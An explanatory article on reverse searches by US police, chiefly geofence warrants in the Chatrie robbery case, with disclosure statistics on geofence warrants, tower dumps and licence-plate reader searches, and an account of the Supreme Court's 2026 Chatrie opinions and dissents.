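# Reverse Searches: Finding Suspects by Querying Whole Populations

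## What is a reverse search, and how does a geofence warrant work?

A reverse search queries records for a place, a phrase, a face or a pattern and returns the people who match. Police use one when they know something about a crime but have no suspect. In the older, more familiar suspect-first search, officers already have someone in mind and go through that person's house, phone or bank records for evidence.

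The best-known reverse search in the United States uses a geofence warrant, a court order that makes a company produce data on the devices inside a defined area during a set time. Google received its first in 2016. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a majority of the Supreme Court held that police carry out a search, in the constitutional sense, when they obtain such data. The case grew out of a robbery in Virginia. The detective tried inquiries that started from a suspect before he tried a reverse search, so the case allows a fairly direct comparison of the two.

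### One robbery, investigated both ways

At about ten to five on the afternoon of 20 May 2019, a man walked into the Call Federal Credit Union in Midlothian, near Richmond. He gave a teller a note demanding $100,000 and showed a gun when she said she could not access that much. He made the manager open the safe and left on foot with $195,000. The police learned from witnesses and surveillance video that he had come from the corner of a neighbouring church and had been holding what looked like a phone to the side of his face.

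In *United States v. Chatrie*, Detective Joshua Hylton first followed two ordinary leads, according to Lauck (2022), the trial judge, who heard two days of testimony. A woman told the police that the robber was her ex-boyfriend, but officers interviewed him, examined his phone and ruled him out. Then an employee at another branch reported someone who wore a traffic vest and drove a blue Buick LaCrosse, the kind of car the robber may have escaped in. Hylton ruled that person out too.

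Both inquiries were suspect-first, meaning that the police looked at one person because someone had given them a reason to. Police can use location data in this kind of inquiry too. If Hylton had wanted to know where the ex-boyfriend's phone had been that afternoon, he could have applied for a warrant naming the account. Google would then have retrieved only that account's records, as its lawyers explained in a 2019 brief reprinted in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume I* (2026), a collection of documents from the case.

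After both leads failed, Hylton applied on 14 June for a geofence warrant. He had no suspect's name, so he asked Google whose phones had been inside a circle on a map during a particular hour. In a brief supporting neither side, Google (2026) said geofence warrants differ from ordinary ones because police search first and find their suspects afterwards. Federal prosecutors instead say that officers had good reason to believe Google's database held information that would help solve the crime, and that they asked for a defined part of the database. Much of the argument over whether such warrants are valid is about which description is better.

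A place is only one possible starting point. The main kinds of reverse search differ in what the police put in.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Place | An area and a time window (geofence warrant), or a cell tower and a time window (tower dump) | The devices whose records put them there, and later the account holders |
| Phrase | Words typed into a search engine, and a time window (keyword warrant) | The people or accounts that searched for those words |
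| Face or vehicle | A photograph of a face, a partial number plate, a description of a car | People or vehicles that resemble it, often in order of similarity |
| Behaviour | A pattern, such as a phone that was near three separate burglaries | The people or devices whose records fit the pattern |

Marlow and Granick, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union who want legislatures to ban these warrants, stress the word "anyone" in the first kind and "every person" in the second, and there is no real dispute on this point. A reverse search produces a list of candidates, most of whom may have nothing to do with the crime. Someone then has to decide which of them to investigate further. In Midlothian, the list had 19 users, and prosecutors charged one.

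### The law a geofence warrant has to satisfy

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from "unreasonable" searches and seizures. It also allows a judge to issue a warrant only "upon probable cause, supported by Oath or affirmation", and only if the warrant "particularly" describes "the place to be searched" and "the persons or things to be seized".

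The people who wrote those words had recent abuses in mind. British customs officers in the American colonies carried writs of assistance, standing orders that let them search any building they chose for smuggled goods. In England, ministers issued general warrants, which left officers to choose whom or what to search. A secretary of state signed a notorious one in 1763, ordering the king's messengers to find the people who had written, printed and published a newspaper issue attacking the government. He named none of them, and the messengers arrested dozens of people. Chatrie's lawyers put the first step of the geofence warrant in this class because it began from an offence and named no suspects.

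Probable cause means a fair probability that evidence of a crime will turn up in the place searched, which is much less than proof. The magistrate, the judicial officer who reviews the application, must find probable cause both that the place holds the things the police want and that those things will help catch or convict someone.

The particularity requirement governs a search's scope, so courts look at the area and time period the search covers and how much it leaves officers to decide. Lauck relied on earlier rulings that a warrant's description should leave "nothing to the discretion of the officer executing the warrant".

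These rules bind the police only if what they do counts as a search. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a recording device on a public telephone booth, courts have asked whether officers intruded on something that a person sought to keep private and that society accepts as reasonably private. For decades, courts usually answered no when a business held the records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that a bank customer had no such privacy claim over cheques and deposit slips held by the bank, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it ruled the same way on the numbers a telephone subscriber dials. Under this principle, called the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection in information they voluntarily give to a business. If the doctrine covered phone location records, the Constitution would not require police to get a warrant before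 asking Google for them.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) took some of those records out of the doctrine's reach. Police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies already suspected Timothy Carpenter. Without a warrant, they ordered a phone carrier to turn over seven days of his cell-site records, which show which antennas a phone connected to and when, and so roughly where it was. The Court held that this was a search. As the Supreme Court recounted in 2026, its reasons were that people carry their phones almost everywhere, that the records let police retrace the movements of someone they had no interest in when the records were made, and that phone owners do not really choose to share them. The Court left open whether obtaining less than seven days of records would also be a search. It also gave no view on tower dumps, in which a carrier lists every phone that connected to given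 towers during a set time.

In *Carpenter*, police already had a suspect, so the case did not settle how the Fourth Amendment applies when they have not identified one. The 2026 decision extended *Carpenter* to two hours of Google's location data and left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Courts ordinarily exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but since *United States v. Leon* (1984) they have admitted it where officers reasonably relied on a warrant that turned out to be defective. This good-faith exception decided Chatrie's motion at trial level. Lauck concluded that the geofence warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence. Hylton had previously obtained three similar geofence warrants from magistrates after consulting prosecutors.

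### How Google came to hold the data

The data came from Location History, a Google service that kept a time-stamped record of where a phone had been. Users could see their past travels on a map, in a feature called Timeline, and get traffic updates and recommendations based on where they usually went. The service also helped Google sell advertising, because Google could tell a business how many people who saw an advertisement later visited the shop, without identifying anyone.

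A phone with Location History on worked out its position from GPS satellites, nearby Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and cell sites, and Google logged it about every two minutes, or 720 times a day. (Lauck also gives a lower figure of 240 a day, or one every six minutes.) The cell-site records in *Carpenter* averaged 101 entries a day. With a strong GPS signal, Google's estimate could come within about 20 metres of the phone, while those records placed Carpenter only within a sector of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. Location History could also estimate height, which could suggest which floor of a building someone was on.

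The service was off until a user turned it on. Google asked people to do so when they set up an account and again when they first opened apps such as Maps, Photos or Assistant. Chatrie turned it on shortly after midnight on 9 July 2018, apparently through Google Assistant. The screen he would have seen described the service as one that "Saves where you go with your devices", and tapping an arrow showed a longer explanation. The service then ran continuously, whether or not he was using the phone, and deleting the app would not have stopped it. How far this counts as voluntary sharing matters a good deal under the third-party doctrine. Google's lawyers emphasised the number of settings a user had to switch on, while Lauck doubted that most users understood what they had agreed to.

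Marlo McGriff, the Google manager in charge of the service, said that roughly a third of active Google users, or "numerous tens of millions" of people, used it in 2019. The Supreme Court gave a figure of more than 500 million users worldwide. Google kept all their records in one database, which it called Sensorvault internally.

### From a circle on a map to three names

Many early geofence warrants asked Google to identify everyone in an area outright. In 2018 Google discussed the problem with law enforcement agencies, including the computer crime section of the US Department of Justice, and settled on a three-step procedure. From then on its policy was to object to any warrant that did not provide for anonymising the data and narrowing the list. No statute required the three steps, which began as Google's policy and which police then wrote into their warrant applications.

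Hylton's application did so. He drew a circle with a 150-metre radius around the credit union, covering about 17.5 acres, including the church and its car park. He asked for an hour of data, from 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. To show probable cause, he cited the video of the robber apparently talking on a phone. He added that people who commit crimes together often communicate by phone, and that nearly every Android phone has a Google account attached. He could not know whether the robber used Location History, which most Google users did not. (The Supreme Court thought the official share of users with it turned on was probably too low to be a good guide, because the total seems to include accounts in countries such as China, where collecting the data is illegal.) Magistrate David Bishop, who seems never to have signed a geofence warrant before, asked no questions and changed nothing.

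On 19 June Hylton reported to the county court that he had executed the warrant five days earlier, and he listed the items seized as "Data". But he did not send the warrant to Google until the next day, 20 June.

**Step one: the scan and the anonymised list.** Google could not know in advance which of its users had been inside the circle. McGriff explained in a sworn declaration in the Supreme Court's joint appendix that Google has to go through all the Location History it stores and run a computation on every set of coordinates to find matches. The scan covers everyone who uses the service, though no officer sees anything while it runs. Google's lawyers argued that this scan makes a geofence request far more intrusive than a tower dump, for which a carrier produces only the records of phones that connected to a particular tower.

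Google then listed the matches without names. It gave each phone a device number and, for each location point, supplied the coordinates, the time, the source of the estimate (Wi-Fi, GPS or cell tower) and a radius showing how uncertain it was. In the Midlothian case, Google sent Hylton 210 points from 19 users on 28 June.

Google set no fixed limit on the size of a geofence, the length of the time window or the number of people on the list. A specialist in its legal department read each warrant and could question the officer, consult Google's lawyers or ask for a new warrant if the area seemed too large.

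**In step two,** the police choose devices from the list and ask for more data about them. The new data covers a longer period and has no geographic limit, so it shows where each phone went before and after it crossed the fence. Jeremy D'Errico, the FBI agent who mapped the data in this case, testified that the purpose is to rule people out. Once the police can see a phone's whole path, they can often eliminate someone who was only driving past or who was in another car park inside the fence. Google expected officers to ask about fewer people than in step one, but it had no rule about how many fewer.

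On 1 July, Hylton emailed Google to ask for additional location data on all 19 devices, without narrowing them down first. He also asked for their subscriber details, which belong to step three. He wrote that the number of devices was "fairly low" and that he wanted to rule out accomplices. He added that if this seemed unreasonable, Google should bear in mind that devices one to nine "may fit the more likely profile of parties involved". He repeated the request the next day and followed up on 8 July. A Google specialist then phoned him and explained that the request did not follow the warrant's three steps or its narrowing requirement.

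On 9 July Hylton asked for data on nine devices, the ones he had already marked as likelier. Lauck found strong signs that he had made no attempt to narrow the list until Google raised the issue. In an email that day, Hylton said he had learned that a larger request would take longer, and he asked Google to start with the nine so that he could get the robber off the street sooner. The two explanations are compatible, and it seems unlikely that he would have cut the list that day without Google's call. He does not appear to have told Google why he picked those nine, and neither he nor Google went back to the magistrate. In practice the only check on the police at this stage was a Google employee on the telephone, who gave Hylton no specific instruction about how far to narrow the list.

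The data came back the same evening and covered 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. Chatrie's lawyers later made a video showing the movements of three of the phones, whose owners they called Mr Blue, Mr Green and Ms Yellow. None of the three was Chatrie. Mr Green's phone spent about 35 minutes at a hospital, passed through the fence at 4:41 and then stayed at one house. Ms Yellow's phone started at a house, stopped near a school, reached the credit union at 4:31, left a few minutes later and went back to the house. Mr Blue's phone left an apartment complex, appeared inside the fence for less than half a minute, stopped at another residence and returned to the complex.

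These records carried no names, but Spencer McInvaille, the defence's expert on phone data, testified that names would not have been hard to find. Tax records show who owns a house, and a few location points combined with social media would probably be enough to identify someone. The records in step two are therefore less anonymous than the word "anonymised" implies. But police need this detail to rule people out. A path from a hospital to a home is good evidence that the phone's owner did not rob a bank, but it is also something the owner might want to keep private.

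In the third step, on 10 July, Hylton asked Google for the names and other subscriber information for three devices, and Google supplied them the next day. One account belonged to Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the geofence about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight after it. Again, there is no sign that Hylton explained his choice of devices to Google or to a magistrate.

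He wrote again on 12 July, asking for any telephone number linked to Chatrie's account and quoting the part of the warrant that listed telephone numbers among the details Google should provide. Google declined to produce anything more, and Lauck regarded the request as an attempt to add a fourth step that nobody had authorised. After more police work, a federal grand jury charged Chatrie in September 2019 with the robbery and a firearms offence.

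### Why a phone outside the fence can appear inside it

Both sides' experts agreed that a geofence can return people who were not there and miss people who were. This is because Google stores each location as a pair of coordinates, which is its best estimate, and a radius in metres around that point. Google aims to set the radius so that about 68 per cent of users are actually inside the circle. If it meets that aim, roughly one in three are outside it.

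When Google answered a geofence warrant, it looked only at each phone's estimated coordinates. If the estimated point fell inside the fence, Google reported the phone as inside, however large the confidence radius around the point. Suppose a phone's estimated location was ten metres inside the edge of a fence like the one in Midlothian, with a confidence radius of 100 metres. Google would report the phone as present even though about half of the circle around that point lay outside the fence. It would also leave out a phone that was inside the fence if its estimated location was just outside.

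In the Midlothian data the largest circle had a radius of about 387 metres and covered more than six times the area of the fence. Lauck noted that, besides the credit union and the church, it contained a restaurant, a Hampton Inn, apartments, a storage business, a home for older people, two busy streets and what looked like several houses. The person with that phone could have been in any of those places. Mr Blue may be a real example of the error. His phone appeared inside the fence once, then 27 seconds later on the road alongside it, and McInvaille thought he might never have entered the area.

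The 20-metre figure that the Supreme Court used to compare Location History with cell-site records therefore needs some care. McGriff gave it as the accuracy possible with a strong GPS signal, which the individual points returned under a warrant may not reach. McGriff also argued that Google built the service for purposes that do not depend on any single point. Timeline, for example, can reliably infer from many points that someone drove from a hotel to a ski resort, even when some of the points are off. By the same reasoning, several consecutive points inside a building give the police much more information than one point near a road. Google did send the police the radius for every point, so an officer who read the data closely could see which points were weak.

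### Google moves the data out of its own reach

Google no longer follows the procedure used in Midlothian. In December 2023 the company announced that it would begin keeping Location History on users' devices. It told the Supreme Court that by July 2025 it had deleted all the data on its servers or moved it to phones, and that it can no longer respond to geofence warrants for Location History. The justices attributed this account to Google and did not test it. Users who want to switch phones can still turn on a backup, which, according to Google's help pages, stores an encrypted copy on the company's servers. For those users, Google is presumably unable to answer a warrant only if it cannot decrypt the copy.

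Google received the most geofence warrants, but Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have received them too. In 2025 the chief judge of the federal appeals court that heard Chatrie's case wrote that Google was the only company known to have responded.

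## How often are reverse searches made, and what do companies disclose?

Most published figures on reverse searches come from the companies that receive the demands, and each company counts differently. The main source for geofence warrants is still a supplement that Google added to its transparency report in August 2021. In *Geofence Warrants*, an article published the following week, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) said that it and other civil liberties organisations had asked Google for the numbers.

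### Google's count for 2018 to 2020

The number of geofence warrants sent to Google rose from 982 in 2018 to 8,396 the following year, and reached 11,554 in 2020, according to Techdirt's *Google Report Shows 'Reverse Warrants' Are Swiftly Becoming Law Enforcement's Go-To Investigative Tool* (2021). Some other sources give roughly 9,000 for 2019, including the Congressional Research Service's *Geofence and Keyword Searches* (2026), which took the figure from a federal appeals court. The first warrant came in 2016, and the numbers stayed small at first. Resch's *Beyond Geofence Warrants*, a 2026 cover story in *Criminal Legal News*, reports an increase of over 1,500 per cent from 2017 to 2018, which would mean about 60 warrants at most in 2017.

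State and local police obtained nearly all of the geofence warrants, and federal agencies obtained only 4 per cent. California led in 2020 with 1,909, about a sixth of the national total, followed by Texas with 824, according to The Markup's *Thousands of Geofence Warrants Appear to Be Missing from a California DOJ Transparency Database* (2021). Google also said that geofence warrants had recently come to make up more than 25 per cent of all warrants it received in the United States.

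Google spokesperson Alex Krasov told The Markup that the company's counts of requests include revised and modified warrants, so one investigation can presumably appear more than once. Krasov did not say how many warrants led Google to hand over data. Google assigns each warrant to the state whose court issued it, even if the police agency is based elsewhere, and counts warrants from federal courts separately.

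California offers a rare chance to check Google's figures against a government's. State law requires agencies to report warrants that have no known target, and the state publishes the reports in a database. The Markup found 41 entries from 2018 to 2020 that clearly described a geofence, while Google's count for the same courts and years was 3,655. Even when the reporters counted every 2020 entry that mentioned Google at all, they found only 186, compared with Google's 1,909.

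Part of the gap arises because the two sources count different things. The state's figures leave out sealed warrants and those sought by federal agencies or by out-of-state police who went to a California court, while Google's include the redrafted warrants. Some entries were also too vague to classify, such as one that read only "warrant". But together these factors seem unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Local agencies report their own warrants, and a spokesman for the state's justice department said the law sets no specific penalty for failing to do so. Google's count is probably a much better guide to how many warrants police sought.

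### What Google has published since

Google has not continued the series in its regular reporting. As of November 2025, Google's *Global requests for user information* gave half-yearly totals through June 2024. It did not list geofence or keyword warrants separately, and it still referred readers to the supplement. In the first half of 2024, Google received 236,520 requests from governments worldwide, concerning 510,794 accounts. The number of requests had more than doubled since the first half of 2020, but the totals do not show how much of that growth came from reverse searches.

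The figures also don't show the effect of Google moving Location History onto users' phones, because the move finished a year after the last period covered. The number of warrants that produce data has presumably fallen to almost nothing. The Congressional Research Service quotes a November 2025 government filing that mentions one exception, for data Google had kept in response to warrants or preservation requests it received before it deleted the rest. Police may still send warrants that Google cannot answer, and a count of requests received would include them.

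The best evidence for the later years is Google's brief in *Chatrie*, in which the company said it had objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants on constitutional grounds since 2022. In over 2,500 of those cases the police never replied, and in most of the others they agreed to narrow or withdraw the warrant. Google did not say how many warrants it received or obeyed over the same period, so the refusal rate is unknown. If police had kept sending warrants at the 2020 pace for three years, 3,000 objections would be less than a tenth of the total.

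Other companies received far fewer geofence warrants than Google in the published figures. Apple reported 36 in 2022 and 26 in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, which gives no counts for Lyft, Snapchat or Uber. The finding in the litigation that only Google was known to have responded covers only what had become public, so another company might have complied with a sealed warrant.

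### Tower dumps and area searches

The three large phone carriers publish figures regularly. The most recent are in AT&T's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2025, Verizon's *United States Transparency Report* (2026) for the first half of 2026, and T-Mobile's *Transparency Report for 2025* (2026).

| Carrier and period | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, July to December 2025 | 7,613 | Demands for all phone numbers registered on a tower, or near a specific area, during a set period |
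| Verizon, January to June 2026 | 6,600 | Warrants or court orders for the numbers of all devices that connected to a specific tower or site |
| T-Mobile, all of 2025 | 16,793 | Tower dumps: everyone whose calls or data a certain tower or area carried |
| T-Mobile, all of 2025 | 54,198 | Area dumps: subscribers who were near a particular area |

The carriers categorise these searches differently. AT&T counts tower and area searches together, while T-Mobile separates them, although its definition of a tower dump also mentions areas. Verizon counts the demands it received, including those it did not fulfil; it released nothing for about 14 per cent of all warrants and orders in that half-year. T-Mobile counts the demands it processed, and it notes that a single demand often authorises several kinds of location data, so its tower and area totals may overlap. Adding the three carriers' figures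 together could also count the same burglary three times, because an officer who does not know which network a suspect uses has good reason to ask all three.

The trend is easier to see within a single carrier. AT&T received 1,034 demands for tower searches in all of 2013, according to ACLU of Northern California's *AT&T's First Transparency Report Reveals Warrantless Demands for Customer Data* (2014). It received 5,477 in the first six months of 2024, according to its *Transparency Report* (2024), and 39 per cent more than that in the last six months of 2025. Verizon's count rose from 3,200 in 2013 to about 8,870 in just the first half of 2017, according to Benton Institute's *Verizon reports spike in government requests for cell 'tower dumps'* (2017). Its latest half-year count is about a quarter below the 2017 figure.

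Resch argues that reverse location searches moved elsewhere when Google withdrew, and that tower dumps now have the central role. The counts only partly support this. AT&T's increase fits the argument, but its numbers had already been rising for a decade while Google was still answering warrants, and Verizon's latest figure is lower than its 2017 figure. Volume is stronger evidence for the argument. T-Mobile processed nearly five times as many area dumps in 2025 as Google received geofence warrants in 2020, the year of Google's highest published count. Even allowing for the different ways of counting, the carriers are now a very large source of this kind of data.

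### Licence-plate readers and their audit logs

Police can search licence-plate reader networks themselves, without sending anyone a demand, so no company reports how many demands it received. The largest body of evidence concerns Flock Safety, whose roadside cameras photograph every passing car and record its plate, make, colour and other features with the time and place. Flock's software keeps an audit log of each search and prompts the officer for a reason, a case number or both.

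Campaigners and journalists have obtained many of these logs from local agencies through public records requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compiled records of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025, an average of about 3,000 per agency. The total is far larger than for geofence warrants, but an officer can run a plate search in seconds and may run several in one investigation. A search can cover thousands of camera networks across the country, even when the officer has no reason to think the car left the area.

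The total of 12 million searches also combines lookups of known plates with reverse searches, such as a request for every white Dodge Charger with a black roof. *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, an article on Have I Been Flocked, a campaign site that collects the logs, quotes that search from the records of Dunwoody, Georgia, along with others for "person on scooter" and "yellow backpack". According to the site, which speculates about the motive, the account that made them did not belong to a police agency. The entries show that people use the system to search by description and that the logs record these searches, but not what share of the total they make up.

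The reasons officers give for searches are often uninformative. The ACLU of Oregon says many officers enter only a word or two, such as "investigation" or "crime", and that reporters at 404 Media and elsewhere found thousands of searches tagged with terms like "ICE" and "deportee". EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyped terms for Romani people in hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025, many of which mentioned no suspected crime. In a review of its 2025 findings, EFF also reported that three agencies had used the network to target activists from Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group. Delaware State Police ran nine such searches in March 2025.

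In May 2026 EFF concluded from millions of logged searches that officers had gone well beyond specific investigations because they did not need a warrant. The logs are good evidence that improper-looking searches happen but weaker evidence of how common they are, since hundreds of offensive entries are a tiny share of millions and an officer who entered a one-word reason may have been making an ordinary inquiry. The logs also don't show how the same officers would behave if they needed a warrant, so EFF's explanation remains an inference.

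According to Have I Been Flocked, the audit logs no longer include the plates searched or the reasons officers typed in. If so, outsiders can still count searches but will find it much harder to work out what they were for.

### One warrant, three thousand people

In 2022 Google asked a federal court in New Mexico to quash a geofence warrant. Google later told the Supreme Court that the warrant covered seven areas totalling 489 acres of Albuquerque. Most were dense residential neighbourhoods, and one contained about 200 homes, a church and a community centre. Another included the Islamic Center of New Mexico for three hours on a Friday afternoon, while more than a thousand people were there for funerals. The warrant would have reached more than 3,000 users, but not the main suspect, because he had never turned on Location History. Law enforcement withdrew the warrant and Google produced no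 data.

Google counts the Albuquerque warrant as one request, just as it does the Midlothian warrant, which returned 19 users. If all 11,554 warrants in 2020 had been like Midlothian's, Google's lists would have held about 220,000 entries, compared with nearly 35 million if all had been like Albuquerque's. The published count would be the same in both cases. Neither total is an estimate, since Google chose the Albuquerque case to show how broad these warrants could be, and one person can appear on many lists.

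The number of people affected by even one warrant depends on which stage of the search is counted. In Midlothian, Google scanned every account with Location History on, a number it put at 592 million in October 2018. It then listed 19 people and named three of them.

The carriers disclose little more. Of the three, only AT&T reports how many searches its demands involved. Its 7,613 demands involved 29,997 searches, or about four each, over an average period of an hour and 18 minutes. It does not track how many phone numbers it hands over. Verizon publishes a figure for the identifiers, such as phone numbers, on which police sought data. The average is 1.8 per warrant or order, and about 93 per cent of warrants and orders sought data on three or fewer. Some 2,400 sought data on more than three, far fewer than the 6,600 tower dumps, so the average cannot reflect the number of phones that a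 typical tower dump returns.

### Searches that no company counts

Many details of individual warrants are secret, at least for a time. When Google challenges a geofence warrant, courts usually seal the proceedings because the investigation is ongoing. The Albuquerque case became public only after a court unsealed it. Jennifer Lynch, a lawyer at EFF, told The Markup that delayed reporting makes it hard for outside lawyers to contest warrants, since they do not know which ones exist.

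Purchases of location data cannot appear in the totals that Google or the carriers publish, because they involve no legal demand. POGO wrote in 2021 that many agencies had started buying phone location data from brokers after *Carpenter*, and Resch describes federal agencies using data from the advertising industry to do much the same thing as a geofence warrant. The totals also leave out data that police collect themselves with a cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone tower and picks up identifying data from every phone nearby.

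Every company's report also omits searches of records that the police already hold. A department can compare a photograph of a face with its own arrest photographs without asking anyone for data. Outsiders can count these searches only if the software logs them and someone obtains the logs, as campaigners did with Flock.

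## What did the Supreme Court decide in Chatrie?

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided that police conduct a Fourth Amendment search when they obtain a phone's location records from a company. This holds even if the records cover only two hours and the phone's owner agreed to let the company keep them. The Court did not decide whether the Midlothian warrant was valid or whether prosecutors could use the evidence.

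Five justices joined the majority opinion, and Neil Gorsuch reached the same result for different reasons. The vote is usually reported as 6–3, but only two of the three dissenters, Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett, said that no search had occurred. Clarence Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent that said the Court should not have decided the question.

### How the case got there

After Lauck held the warrant invalid but admitted the evidence anyway, Chatrie appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. In 2024 a divided panel upheld the ruling for a different reason. It held that the police had not conducted a search, and so did not need a warrant, because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of location data to Google. Judge Wynn dissented, concluding that there was a search and that the warrant was invalid.

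The full court then reheard the case, and in 2025 it affirmed Lauck's ruling in a single sentence. The judges split 7 to 7, in separate opinions, on whether a search had occurred. Most of the seven who thought it had also thought the warrant was defective, but most of them would have admitted the evidence anyway because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith.

Chatrie also asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the good-faith exception, but the Court agreed to hear only whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment. The federal government mainly argued that they could not have, because no search took place and Hylton had obtained a warrant only as a precaution.

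### Justice Kagan's argument

Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. She argued that each reason the Court gave in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly to Location History. Google's records were more precise and more frequent than the carrier's in that case. They also belonged more to the user, because Google's users look up where they have been and can edit the entries, whereas most people do not know that their carrier keeps cell-site records and would never ask to see them. Kagan compared the service to a personal journal, and to the emails and photographs that people keep on Google's servers and still regard as theirs.

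Kagan then extended *Carpenter* from people to places. In 2018 the Court had said that, because of the carrier's records, police have in effect been following a suspect all along, whoever he turns out to be. Kagan wrote that, because of Google's records, any place the police later become interested in, whether a crime scene, a protest march or a private home, has likewise in effect been under watch the whole time.

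This matters for reverse searches because *Carpenter* alone does not fit them well. The concern in that case was that police could reconstruct one man's life over a week, whereas a geofence warrant begins by taking a little data from many people. The first list in Midlothian held only about 11 location points per person, so the government could plausibly say that nobody on it had been tracked the way Carpenter was. Kagan responded by considering what the database lets police do, as well as how much they took from each person. Officers in the past could tail a car if they were willing to spend the time, but they could not go back and find out who had been at a rally last month. If lower courts follow this reasoning, the government will find it hard to argue that a reverse search is less intrusive because each person on the list loses only a few minutes of privacy. The right still belongs to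 individuals, though. The Court held that police invade the privacy of the phone's owner, and it did not suggest that anyone has a right against the surveillance of a place as such.

The government argued that movements over a period as short as two hours reveal little, since one stop at a doctor's office does not show the reason for the visit. Kagan replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer is the kind of thing people expect to keep private, and that police can choose the place and hour to see who turns up. She also said that the Court had never made Fourth Amendment protection depend on how much officers learn. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it treated the use of a thermal imager on a house as a search even though the device was unlikely to detect anything intimate, and the recordings in *Katz* lasted only 18 minutes. A time limit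 would also be easy to get around. If it were six hours, an officer could ask for data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

The government relied on *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which the Court found no search when police used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. Kagan distinguished the case because the beeper was a crude device and the car was on public roads. A year after *Knotts*, the Court held that monitoring a beeper inside a private home was a search. At oral argument the government accepted that tracking someone into a home for two hours would "probably" be a search as well, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan thought this concession defeated the government's argument, since an officer cannot know in advance where the data will lead. This is probably her best point about duration, because the second batch of data in Midlothian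 did show other people's phones going to houses, a school and a hospital.

That left the third-party doctrine. The government said that Location History, unlike cell-site records, was an optional extra that roughly two-thirds of Google's users did without. Kagan pointed out that Google prompted people repeatedly to turn it on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. The prompt did not tell them how often Google would record their location, how precisely, or that the government might obtain the records. (Alito noted that Google does advise users that it may share location data with law enforcement. The two statements are compatible, because Kagan was describing the prompt and Alito was describing what Google tells its users more generally.)

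Kagan also thought the government's approach was unworkable. Its lawyer had said the case would be "much closer" if 80 per cent of account holders used the service. Kagan asked whether people would then lose protection when a feature became less popular, and what would happen if nearly everyone in one age group used a feature but few others did. Almost everything on a smartphone requires some opt-in, including sending an email or uploading a photograph. She concluded that people do not, in the legally relevant sense, share private information with third parties just by doing ordinary things on their phones.

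### Justice Gorsuch's route through property

Gorsuch agreed that the police had searched Chatrie's data but would have dropped the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test from *Katz*. He argued that the test has no basis in the Constitution's text, and that nobody knows whether it depends on the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they ought to expect. He would ask instead whether the government searched one of the things the Fourth Amendment lists. One of these is a person's "effects", which in 1791 seems to have meant almost any personal property.

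In his view, Location History was Chatrie's property. Google's agreement called it the user's information, Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, and Google promised to protect it from unauthorised access. Virginia's computer crime law treats computer data as property, as do similar laws in Texas and Georgia. Chatrie still owned the data after storing it with Google, just as a driver who hands the keys to a valet still owns the car.

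Gorsuch also placed the search earlier than the majority did. Kagan wrote that police searched when they acquired the data, while Gorsuch wrote that the government was already searching when it compelled Google to go through Chatrie's records at step one. He discussed only Chatrie, but Google ran the same scan on every user's records, so his reasoning could make the scan a search of everyone in the database.

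The weak point is whether users own these records. Alito argued that the police never received the Location History files, only a spreadsheet of facts that Google had drawn from them, and that nobody owns the facts about where they were at a given hour. If Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, Alito wrote, he could not object to the police asking the proofreader whether he had been at the credit union. The law professor Matthew Tokson thought the data might be Chatrie's property but said no legal authority establishes that it is (*Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision*, Dorf on Law, 2026). The privacy scholar Daniel Solove (TeachPrivacy, 2026) is generally sceptical of property theories of personal data. He thinks this one works better under the Fourth Amendment than for consumer privacy, but he also doubts that users own the data.

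No other justice joined Gorsuch, and Tokson observed in a later Dorf on Law post, *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (2026), that Gorsuch's approach had gained no support on the Court in eight years. It has admirers outside the Court. AEI's *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie* called the majority's reasoning a lost opportunity to put privacy on firmer legal ground, and Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* suggested that Gorsuch's opinion may matter more in the long run than Kagan's. Kagan wrote that the two approaches will often lead to the same result because property law helps shape what people expect to keep private.

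### The dissents

Alito dissented in *Carpenter* and still thinks it was wrongly decided, but most of his argument takes it as given. The Court had described *Carpenter* as narrow and had relied on the long period the records covered, the private places they could reveal, and the fact that phone users have no practical way to avoid creating them. Alito thought Chatrie's claim was much weaker on each count. The data covered two hours, the geofence centred on a credit union (a public place), and most Google users did not use the service. He therefore saw no reason to depart from *Miller*, the bank records case. In his view, Chatrie gave his location to a business that used it for its own purposes, including advertising, and took the risk that the business would pass it on.

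Kagan objected that the geofence also covered a church and that step two had no geofence. Alito replied that Chatrie had claimed no privacy interest in the church and could not rely on other people's rights. He added that if the data revealed someone's movements in a private place, a court could exclude that part and keep the rest. This answer is reasonable for Chatrie, but it does little for the other 18 people on the list. Prosecutors never charged them, so they had no criminal case in which to ask a court to exclude the data.

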